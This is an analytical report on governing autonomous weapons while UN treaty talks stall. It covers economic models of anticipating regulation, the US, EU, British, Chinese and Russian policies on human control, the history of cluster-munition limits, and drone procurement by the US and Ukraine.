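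In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the federal government had reduced the acreage it required and offered owners guarantees against further restrictions. This fits the theory, because owners had less to lose by waiting. The study also found that managers of public forests in the Pacific Northwest cut less timber when restrictions became likely. Unlike private owners, these managers don't keep the proceeds of cutting early. A defence ministry is closer to the private owner in that it keeps the benefit of a weapon it buys, but its officials may also worry about the scandal of buying one just before it becomes illegal.

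### Complying before the rule exists

If the expected rule would regulate a weapon without banning it, the buyer can meet the rule before it binds anyone. This early compliance is a middle course between holding back and carrying on. For example, an army might limit how long a drone may search on its own, or require the manufacturer to log why the system chose a target.

Early compliance makes sense when designing a feature in costs less than the expected cost of adding it later. If converting the weapon after the rule arrives costs b, that expected cost today is b × h/(r + h). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the feature costs 10 now and 20 later, and r is still 0.05. Building it in now is cheaper as long as h is above 0.05. The ministry in the earlier example stopped holding back on a weapon the treaty would ban once h fell to 0.15. So as hopes for a treaty fade, states can keep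 complying early with its regulations after they have stopped holding back on the weapons it would ban.

Governments can sincerely adopt some of a treaty's requirements while opposing the treaty, because the required features may be useful in themselves. Commanders want reliable weapons whether or not any rule mentions reliability. If an army would have wanted a feature anyway, adopting it is not evidence that the army was anticipating a rule.

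### The value of waiting

The first formula assumes that the risk of a ban stays constant. A year without a treaty therefore does not change the ministry's position, and if buying is profitable at all, it is profitable immediately. But ministries sometimes expect to learn something by a particular date, and then waiting can be right even if buying would already be profitable. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is the standard book on this question.

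Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The option to wait is therefore worth $86, and the firm loses it by building now because it cannot get its money back. Under the usual rule, the firm would build at any cost up to $1,100, but a firm that can wait should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that with reasonable numbers it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

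The same reasoning applies to a weapon if a conference next year will either ban it or settle that no ban is coming. With the same invented figures (cost 100, benefit 20 a year, discount rate 5%), buying now has a positive net value if the chance of a ban is below about 79%, but waiting a year is better if that chance is above 15%. At even odds, buying now is worth about 110 and waiting about 143. A fairly small chance of a ban is therefore enough to justify a short delay, provided the conference settles the matter.

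When talks stall and each conference is likely to produce only another mandate for more talks, a ministry learns little by waiting for the next one. Waiting then loses its value, even if the long-run chance of a treaty is unchanged. Procurement officials who have watched one mandate follow another since 2021 may reasonably conclude that the expert group's 2028 report isn't worth waiting for. Pindyck notes that waiting also loses its value when a rival may get there first or an opportunity is about to expire. Most armies now describe military AI in those terms.

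How much this matters in practice is less certain than the mathematics. Pindyck wrote in 1990 that the literature was largely theoretical and called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing". Some later evidence comes from climate policy. In *Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement*, Ramadorai and Zeni (2023) found that uncertainty about carbon regulation reduces companies' efforts to cut emissions, but that changes in how costly companies expect the regulation to be have a larger effect. If armies respond similarly, the expected strength and date of a treaty matter more than uncertainty about it.

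### A company offered a voluntary limit

A company facing possible regulation can offer to restrain itself instead. Suppose a voluntary limit on military uses of its software would cost it 10 and prevent a binding rule that would cost it 30. The company should accept the limit if the rule would otherwise have a probability above one third, because the rule's expected cost would then be more than 10.

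Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analysed this bargain for polluters. In their model, a regulator offers a company an agreement, and if they don't agree, the legislature imposes a law with some probability. They showed that with a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much pollution it cuts depends on that probability. A more likely law generally leads to a stricter agreement, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement can (but need not) cut pollution by the amount that is best for society.

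The one-in-three threshold therefore applies only if the limit is a fixed offer. If the terms are negotiable and the chance of a binding rule falls to 20%, the company will refuse a limit that costs 10 but accept one that costs up to 6. As a treaty becomes less likely, voluntary commitments should weaken before they disappear. Agreement is harder with several companies, because each can benefit from avoiding a law while the others pay to meet the voluntary limit. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) examined an industry that faces a tax if it misses a collective target, and found that some companies still have a reason to take part.

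Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, replaced the regulator with consumers, who can campaign for a law but find it costly to organise. In their model, companies can prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough that a law would no longer gain consumers much. They tested this with data on toxic chemicals and found that companies released less where membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, had grown. Larger conservation groups can also organise boycotts and bad publicity, so the result is good evidence that companies respond to organised pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond specifically to the prospect of a law.

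Both models assume that voluntary restraint can prevent binding rules. But no company's promise will change Russia's vote in Geneva, and a treaty would bind companies only through their own governments' laws. The threat of regulation that a company can influence is mostly national. Stalled talks make it less likely that its government will have a treaty to implement, but parliament could still legislate on its own, and the stall could even make that more likely.

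Segerson and Miceli also took the probability of a law as given and assumed that companies keep their agreements. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped both assumptions. In his model, companies lobby the legislature to soften the law, and the only way to enforce a voluntary agreement is to pass the law later. A company keeps its commitment only if doing so costs less than lobbying and complying with the law, with those later costs discounted for the delay. Some companies may sign only to postpone legislation, without intending to comply.

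The longer a rule is delayed, the less it affects decisions today. Suppose breaking a commitment would certainly bring the rule that costs 30, but only after twelve years, which is less time than the Geneva talks have already lasted. At a discount rate of 10%, that future cost is worth less than 10 today, so the company breaks a commitment that costs 10 to keep. Softening the rule has a similar effect. If deletions from the draft cut the rule's cost to the company from 30 to 15, the company would need to think the rule had a two-thirds chance of passing, instead of one third, before it accepted the same limit.

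*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) gives a rival explanation of why voluntary schemes appear. Public voluntary programmes can be weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition makes a tax impossible. Voluntary commitments would then multiply because a binding rule is blocked, so a long list of company pledges during stalled talks could reflect either fear of a rule or the lack of one. The strictness of the pledges is more informative than their number, because a company that gives up profitable work probably fears something, while one that promises what it already does has little to lose.

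### Do ministries and firms really look ahead?

Some defence ministries consider expected rules when they review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the ICRC, reports that some states let reviewers consider likely future law as well, to avoid paying for a weapon that a treaty will soon restrict. British reviewers try to allow for "likely future developments in the law of armed conflict". Norway directs its reviewers to consider rules that "may be expected to enter into force for Norway in the near future", and to give particular weight to legal views that Norway has put forward internationally.

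The Norwegian wording closely matches the hazard in the first formula, including its focus on whether the rule will bind Norway. It also shows how a stall in the talks could influence a purchase through routine review. A reviewer who thought in October 2026 that a protocol was coming in 2028 had a reason to mention it, but by December that reason was much weaker.

Few countries have such a procedure, however. The ICRC (2016) knew of only 15 to 20 of the protocol's 174 parties that carried out their own reviews. An instruction to consider future law also doesn't prove that a reviewer has ever stopped a purchase because of it. The buyers most affected by stalled talks may be states that would willingly join a treaty but have no office responsible for considering one.

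The evidence for companies is better, though it comes from climate policy. Ramadorai and Zeni used a yearly questionnaire in which listed North American companies report what climate regulation they expect, what emissions cuts they plan and how much they emit. From 2011 to 2015, while governments were working towards a new climate agreement, companies on average expected less and less from future regulation, and their emissions rose. After the Paris Agreement of December 2015, they cut emissions sharply. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, companies lowered their expectations and pushed their planned cuts further into the future. Ramadorai and Zeni's model, fitted to the earlier years, predicted how emissions changed after the announcement.

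This is probably the closest measured parallel to how stalled talks might affect companies. But the companies answered voluntarily, may have tailored their answers to please investors, and faced falling oil prices in 2015. The cost would also fall on polluting equipment already in place, where expecting a rule should lead companies to hold back rather than rush. And a carbon levy comes from a company's own government, while a weapons treaty mostly constrains its customers.

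### Reputation without a legal threat

A stall should eventually undo companies' voluntary commitments if they limit themselves only because they fear regulation, but not necessarily if they do it for their reputation. Ramadorai and Zeni estimated that the reputational benefit of cutting emissions was worth about 15% of the expected cost of the carbon levy. For the invented company, that benefit would be 4.5, which is not enough to justify a limit costing 10. It would, however, lower the chance of a binding rule needed to make the limit worthwhile from about 33% to 18%.

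On these figures, reputation helps but doesn't replace the threat of a levy. In the model, reputation works through competition, because a company that keeps polluting loses more when its rivals cut back. Other companies therefore follow when a leading company cuts back, and would also follow if it reversed course. Reputation also strengthens the response to regulation more when the levy is larger, so the 15% may not hold once companies stop expecting a levy.

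Some motives for voluntary commitments remain even when no new law is expected. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that gave companies that joined voluntarily less paperwork, more flexible permits and faster reviews. Military AI companies have to satisfy customers and employees, some of whom want opposite things. An engineer may quit over a weapons contract, while a defence ministry may switch suppliers if a company refuses one. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a company to adopt fewer limits as easily as more. When these motives conflict, a company's commitment probably depends more on its labour market and orders than on the talks in Geneva.

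### Expectations that make themselves true

So far, h and the chance of a law have been taken as given, but purchases can change them. In *Emission caps and investment in green technologies*, Biais and Landier (2025) modelled companies that choose whether to invest in clean technology and a government that cannot commit itself to future limits. In their model, either expectation about a cap proves correct if enough companies hold it. If companies expect a cap, they invest, the technology becomes cheaper, and the government can easily impose the cap. If they expect no cap, they invest little, the technology stays expensive, and the government doesn't act.

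Something similar could happen with weapons. A government that has built its forces around autonomous drones has much more to lose from a ban than one that has held back, and will probably resist it. Governments had little to lose from the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which probably made it easier to accept. If stalled talks lead treaty supporters to buy autonomous weapons, some will stop supporting the treaty, making it less likely regardless of Russia's veto. The treaty could instead become more likely if armies that build in human control early find that it has few drawbacks.

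In Campiglio, Lamperti and Terranova's (2023) model of future carbon prices, a government that announces strict plans without firm commitment can lose credibility. Companies then invest in polluting equipment, which makes the plans harder to carry out. Similarly, a review conference that raises hopes of a treaty and then fails may weaken expectations of a treaty more than a conference that nobody expected to succeed.

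### What each response predicts

Buyers and companies can respond to an expected rule by holding back, rushing, complying early or ignoring it. How they behave when a treaty becomes less likely should depend on which response they chose.

| Response | When it makes sense | If a treaty becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | A ban would make existing weapons useless | Purchases rise |
| Rush | A ban would spare existing weapons, and the buyer would otherwise wait | Purchases slow down |
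| Comply early | A lawful version exists and is cheaper to build now than later, or a voluntary limit may head off a stricter rule | New designs include fewer safeguards, and companies loosen their limits |
| Ignore | The need is urgent, the weapon is cheap or easy to convert, or the buyer can stay outside the treaty | Nothing changes |

Total purchases could stay flat even if some buyers are holding back and others are rushing, because the two effects can cancel out. Purchases can also rise for reasons unrelated to the talks. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made drones more valuable to almost every army while the talks were failing to produce a treaty. That should increase purchases everywhere, including in the states that block a treaty, whereas lower expectations of a treaty should increase them mainly in the states that would have joined one.

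Timing also helps to separate the explanations. If expectations matter, purchases and company policies should shift after news that changes the odds of a rule, such as the failed review conferences of 2021 and 2026, and they should shift more for expensive, long-lived systems than for disposable drones. A company that set limits because it feared regulation should loosen them after such a failure, while one that set them to protect its reputation should do so only when its customers, staff or rivals change.

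## National policies adopted while no treaty exists

A government that expects no treaty soon, or wants none, can still write rules for its own forces. Such a rule is an interim national policy if no international rule exists and the government can withdraw it alone. "Interim" describes the legal situation, not the government's intention. The US Department of Defense, for example, has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and has never presented it as a stopgap.

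### How a policy differs from a treaty duty

A national policy binds only the forces of the state that wrote it. In July 2026, a Russian drone flying without any link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. American and European policies did not apply to that attack, and neither would a treaty that Russia had declined to join. A treaty's wider scope therefore matters mainly among states willing to accept one.

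A policy is also easier to abandon than a treaty. Lithuania had to give six months' notice before it left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025. A state that leaves the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over. An American president can cancel a policy with only a signature. In June 2026 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's memorandum on AI and national security, which was less than twenty months old, and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

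Outside checking is not as much weaker under a national policy than under the CCW as people tend to assume, because the CCW has no inspectors. Its parties report to one another and can accuse each other of breaking a legal duty, whereas outsiders can only ask about a national policy. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon about its reviews of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system. Congress can find out more, because the Pentagon has to tell the defence committees about changes to its policy within 30 days and report to them each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. This is a check on the Pentagon, but much of what the committees learn stays secret, and they answer to American voters rather than to the people the weapons might hit.

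### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012 to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the causes the directive lists include jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. The directive's best-known rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

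The term "appropriate" has no fixed definition. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva expert group, the US government called it a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding whether to launch the weapon and where and how long it may search, without seeing the target it picks. The directive therefore allows autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

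Other officials have described the directive as much stricter. A Defense Department official, citing the directive, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" means approving each attack, the directive has never required that. The official may have meant only that a person launches the weapon. When a government alone interprets its own rule, nobody can make it choose between the two readings.

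The procedure is more demanding than the principle. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Three kinds of system have been exempt from the start:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected
- supervised defences that shoot down incoming fire at a crewed base or ship
- non-lethal electronic attacks on equipment

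Every system, exempt or not, must pass a legal review and realistic tests. The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the tests to show that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. This last requirement limits an unsupervised drone more than the general language about judgment does.

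Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for programme managers and a working group to guide weapons through review, but no major new limits. The revision also added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attacks by other equipment.

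Neither version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is good evidence that the United States was responding to the lack of agreement in Geneva or anticipating a treaty. Ashton Carter signed the first version in 2012, a year before the CCW decided to discuss the subject. Human Rights Watch had published its first call for a ban only two days before he signed, too late to influence the text. The 2023 revision came after the failed review conference of 2021, but Pentagon rules required a refresh after ten years anyway, and Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, had said in 2022 that the original approach remained sound.

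### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and called for a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the yearly reviews as a way to keep pace with AI. The reviews also make changing the policy routine.

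The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and warns that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It does not mention the Geneva talks. It calls for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each of those words. Nothing in it specifies which of the directive's reviews and tests should survive. (It also sets terms for the companies that supply the military with AI.)

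A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) argued that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He warned that an adversary could provoke such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, and he asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. The risk of losing access to bases is a good argument for strict national rules, partly because a government that needs foreign bases has its own reasons to avoid accidents abroad, whatever it thinks of a treaty.

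The update was due on 3 September. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, 谭 (2026) relayed the Washington Post's finding that the Pentagon was still revising the text, and added that no new version had been published by late September. No report of one had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. It is unknown whether officials missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it.

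The revision could also change what the policy covers. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and decides what to strike, as well as the drone that carries out the attack. The current directive exempts a missile from senior review if an operator selects the target, even when software proposed that target and the operator had a few seconds to agree. The revision could tighten the policy by closing this gap and also loosen it by shortening the tests.

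Congress may settle some of this first. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the military would have to record failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would restore part of what the president had just cancelled.

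The Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its sponsors evidently think human control is compatible with buying many more of the weapons. Getting the tests done may be harder, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds.

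### Required at home, deleted in Geneva

The deadline for the new directive fell the day before American and Russian diplomats deleted safeguards from the text in Geneva. The 2023 directive contains close equivalents of several of those safeguards, and the Senate draft is even closer on some points.

| Removed in Geneva | 2023 directive | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Tests must show that the weapon works as anticipated; AI must be reliable | Much the same tests, with fail-safe mechanisms |
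| Traceability and explainability | AI must be traceable, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | No such step for autonomous weapons | Supervision and the ability to intervene, but no review of each target |
| International law beyond the law of war | Law of war, applicable treaties and rules of engagement | International law in general, as well as the law of war |

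The American directive also includes ethical principles, while the diplomats in Geneva removed the provision on ethics altogether. However, the directive does not require human review of targets, as another deleted clause would have. The Xinhua report treats the directive's reliance on human judgment as similar to that clause, but the American rule is weaker. The United States' opposition to the clause was therefore consistent with its own policy.

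The other deletions are harder to explain, but the transcript of the open session on 3 September, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), suggests one possible reason. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because they were neither agreed terms in the law of war nor commonly understood. He had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. These objections account for some of the text deleted before the final night.

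Legal vocabulary might explain an objection to "explainable", but it is a weaker explanation for "reliable", which the White House had defined in one sentence three months earlier. More probably, the American delegation objected less to the content than to its inclusion in an international text. The Pentagon can decide what "reliable" means in its own directive and delete the word at the next yearly review. If the word is in a text that 128 states have agreed, other governments can quote it, and deleting it would take everyone's consent. The pending revision would have made this concern more pressing, since the diplomats could not know what the new directive would contain. That is an inference from the timing, and no American official has given it as a reason.

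Even the fuller Geneva draft might not have settled who is responsible for a death like those in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once jamming cuts a drone off, the only human input is the instructions people gave before launch, when they approved a category of target without seeing the target itself. The directive also leaves the question of responsibility open. Its limits on time and area reduce the number of people an unsupervised weapon could hit by mistake, but a drone can stay within them and still explode beside the wrong people.

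### A disputed standard becomes a funding rule

The European Union has put a version of "meaningful human control" into law. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development, with a budget of almost €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation, adopted in April 2021, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets when they strike people. Projects on early warning and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

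The European Parliament had pressed for such an exclusion while the fund was under negotiation. In 2018 it had also called for talks on a binding treaty, so it wanted the funding rule in addition to a treaty, not as a substitute.

The rule's narrow wording does not cover a weapon that attacks only tanks or radars, or one that can operate under human control, even if an army later switches that control off. The rule also applies only to the fund's own money, so France or Germany could pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget.

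Within those limits, though, the rule requires a check by someone other than the buyer, which the American directive does not. Applicants must assess the ethics of their own projects, and the European Commission screens proposals with the help of independent experts before it pays. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, but screeners must accept or reject each proposal, so they can't leave the question open as diplomats can. Over several years such decisions could give the phrase a practical meaning, although the public sees little of the reasoning. To keep the exclusion after 2027, the EU will have to write it into whatever replaces the fund.

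### British, Chinese and Russian positions

Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or only setting the limits within which it operates. The government had abandoned its demanding 2017 definition of autonomous weapons, and it declined to adopt a new one when a House of Lords committee asked for an official definition in 2023. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which British weapons the policy covers.

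The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three policy formulations used by Australia's coalition partners, including the American and British ones. That supports Austria's complaint that national interpretations are multiplying. These interpretations also influence each other. The draft before the expert group in March 2026, quoted by Reuters in ThePrint, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines "context appropriate" from British policy, "judgment" from American policy and "control", the word campaigners want. National policies supplied much of the international text's vocabulary, which may be one reason governments could agree on the phrase while still disagreeing about what it requires.

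China has published positions for international use, but no counterpart to the American directive that shows which officials must approve a weapon. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. A weapon was unacceptable only if it had all of several features, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it without giving up anything it is likely to build.

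Russia has told the United Nations that its defence ministry adopted a concept in 2022 for developing and using weapons with AI. This fits its argument in Geneva that each state should choose its own form of human control. The published outline contains very few commitments that an outsider could check. The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that Russian forces have at least experimented with drones that complete an attack without an operator.

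### Shared texts that bind nobody

Governments have also tried to spread national practice through joint declarations. The clearest example is the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023, three weeks after the revised directive. Its endorsers promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are largely the directive's own procedures. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left it out. Fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, most of them American allies or partners, but China, Russia and India had not.

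The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Endorsements | Major powers |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | United States and China endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | United States endorsed, China did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 governments present | Neither endorsed |

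Russia endorsed none of the summit texts. The Spanish summit was planned for September 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but took place five months later. The texts became more detailed from one summit to the next, which may have put off some governments, but a simpler explanation for the American withdrawal is that the new administration that took office in 2025 was less interested in shared principles for military AI.

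Supporters of voluntary texts argue that they can include states that would reject a treaty, and that habits formed under them make a later treaty easier. The Hague summit did include such states. But the United States and China gave up almost nothing by endorsing its text, and could decline the next one just as easily. A state has to announce that it is leaving a treaty, but it can drop a declaration by no longer attending the meetings, and its name stays on the list of states that endorsed the earlier text.

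### The one per cent limit on cluster munitions

American policy on cluster munitions is a longer test of whether a national limit survives without a treaty. These weapons scatter many small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, after the end of 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, a senior commander had to approve any use of munitions that exceeded that limit.

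Gates said the policy was meant to reduce harm to civilians while keeping a weapon he considered legitimate and useful. The timing suggests it was also a response to a treaty banning most cluster munitions, which more than 100 states had agreed on three weeks earlier and the United States opposed. So a treaty adopted elsewhere probably did more to produce this policy than the absence of one.

The United States also wanted a binding rule in the CCW, on terms closer to its own policy. The draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed states to postpone limits on others for up to twelve years. The talks failed in November 2011 because about 50 states, most of them supporters of the stricter treaty, rejected the draft as too weak. The United States then said it would continue its own policy, and it did so for six more years. In the autonomous weapons talks, by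 contrast, it has opposed a binding rule.

On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped the deadline thirteen months before it was due to take effect, so the strict part of the policy never applied. The Pentagon did this because it considered the weapons important in a large war, at a time of high tension with North Korea, and did not have enough replacements that met the limit. The maker of one weapon that was supposed to meet it had announced the end of production the year before. Commanders could now approve the use of older stocks until better weapons arrived, with no end date.

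The failure of the CCW talks does not explain the reversal. The talks had ended six years earlier, and the Pentagon had kept its policy since then. Adopting the draft protocol would not have prevented the reversal either if the United States had used the protocol's twelve-year postponement, which would still have been running in 2017. The protocol could have made a difference in the mid-2020s, when the old stocks would have become unlawful for American forces under a deadline that no deputy secretary could remove with a memo.

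Congress's restriction on cluster munitions lasted longer than the Pentagon's deadline, but officials set both aside when they judged the military need great enough. Since the late 2000s, Congress's spending laws had barred exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In July 2023, President Biden used a legal power to waive that restriction and send Ukraine artillery shells with a failure rate that the Pentagon put at up to 2.35%.

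Directive 3000.09 allows a similar exception. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists a provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. Writing the reviews into law, as the Senate committee proposes, would stop a future secretary from quietly dropping them. The law's effect in a war would depend on who may grant waivers, and for how long.

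## Buying and deploying weapons before a rule arrives

Defence budgets rarely show which weapons can choose their own targets. They list drones by size or role, and human pilots steer most of the drones now used in Ukraine. Drone spending is only a rough guide to how many autonomous weapons a government has. It is still useful because new software can make some piloted drones autonomous, and the same factories can build both kinds.

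### The United States

The Pentagon announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 and promised to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. It wanted "attritable" systems, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon chose the Switchblade 600, an explosive drone that circles until it has a target, and drones from Anduril and Performance Drone Works. When the two years ended, a former official said only hundreds of systems had reached the forces. Officials told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract.

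Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, then essentially absorbed Replicator. Public budget figures for the two are incomplete, but the change in scale is obvious.

| Budget year | Replicator, then its successor |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million, which the Pentagon asked to move from other programmes |
| 2024 | $200 million from Congress |
| 2025 | $500 million requested |
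| 2026 | $225.9 million received |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion requested |

The 2027 request is about 240 times what the office received the year before. This is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The figure exaggerates the change because the Pentagon was also consolidating spending. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives a fairer comparison. It reports that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and related logistics in 2027. That is a fourfold rise, although the categories do not match exactly.

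Much of the $53.6 billion is not for weapons that attack on their own. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The rest is for personnel and institutions.

Congress may not provide most of it either. The $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. By September, the House and the committees that had finished their bills had matched only the other $1 billion, which is in the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to withhold some of the office's money until the Pentagon delivered overdue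 reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill includes a further $3 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that he wanted about $50 billion through reconciliation to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. It is unclear whether he meant the $53.6 billion.

Hegseth had already announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which would buy and operate uncrewed systems but needs legislation. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that its start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill that might not pass. The United States has promised these weapons on a huge scale, but the only deliveries it has publicly described under Replicator number in the hundreds.

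### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine buys drones to use them almost immediately. Many people doubted President Zelensky when he first promised a million drones a year. In July 2026 he said that the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). According to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

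Ukraine signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Ministry of Defence, *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*, 2026). That is about $8 billion (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026). By October the ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). The increase in that headline should be almost 270%, and it counts deliveries, not production. The number of drones seems to have grown much faster than the cost, which suggests that the average drone got cheaper, though the periods differ and the mix of types may have changed.

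Most of these are small drones that a pilot flies through a video headset. Ukraine also ordered over 22,000 ground robots in 2026, by its defence ministry's count, but most carry supplies, and combat robots are the smallest group. The clearest figure for AI is much smaller than the totals: the software company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 AI guidance modules under a Pentagon contract, ten times the size of its previous one, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. Such modules typically keep a drone on a target after the pilot has picked it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A drone that only does this is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because a person selected the target. But it carries a camera and a computer, and with different software it could search for targets itself.

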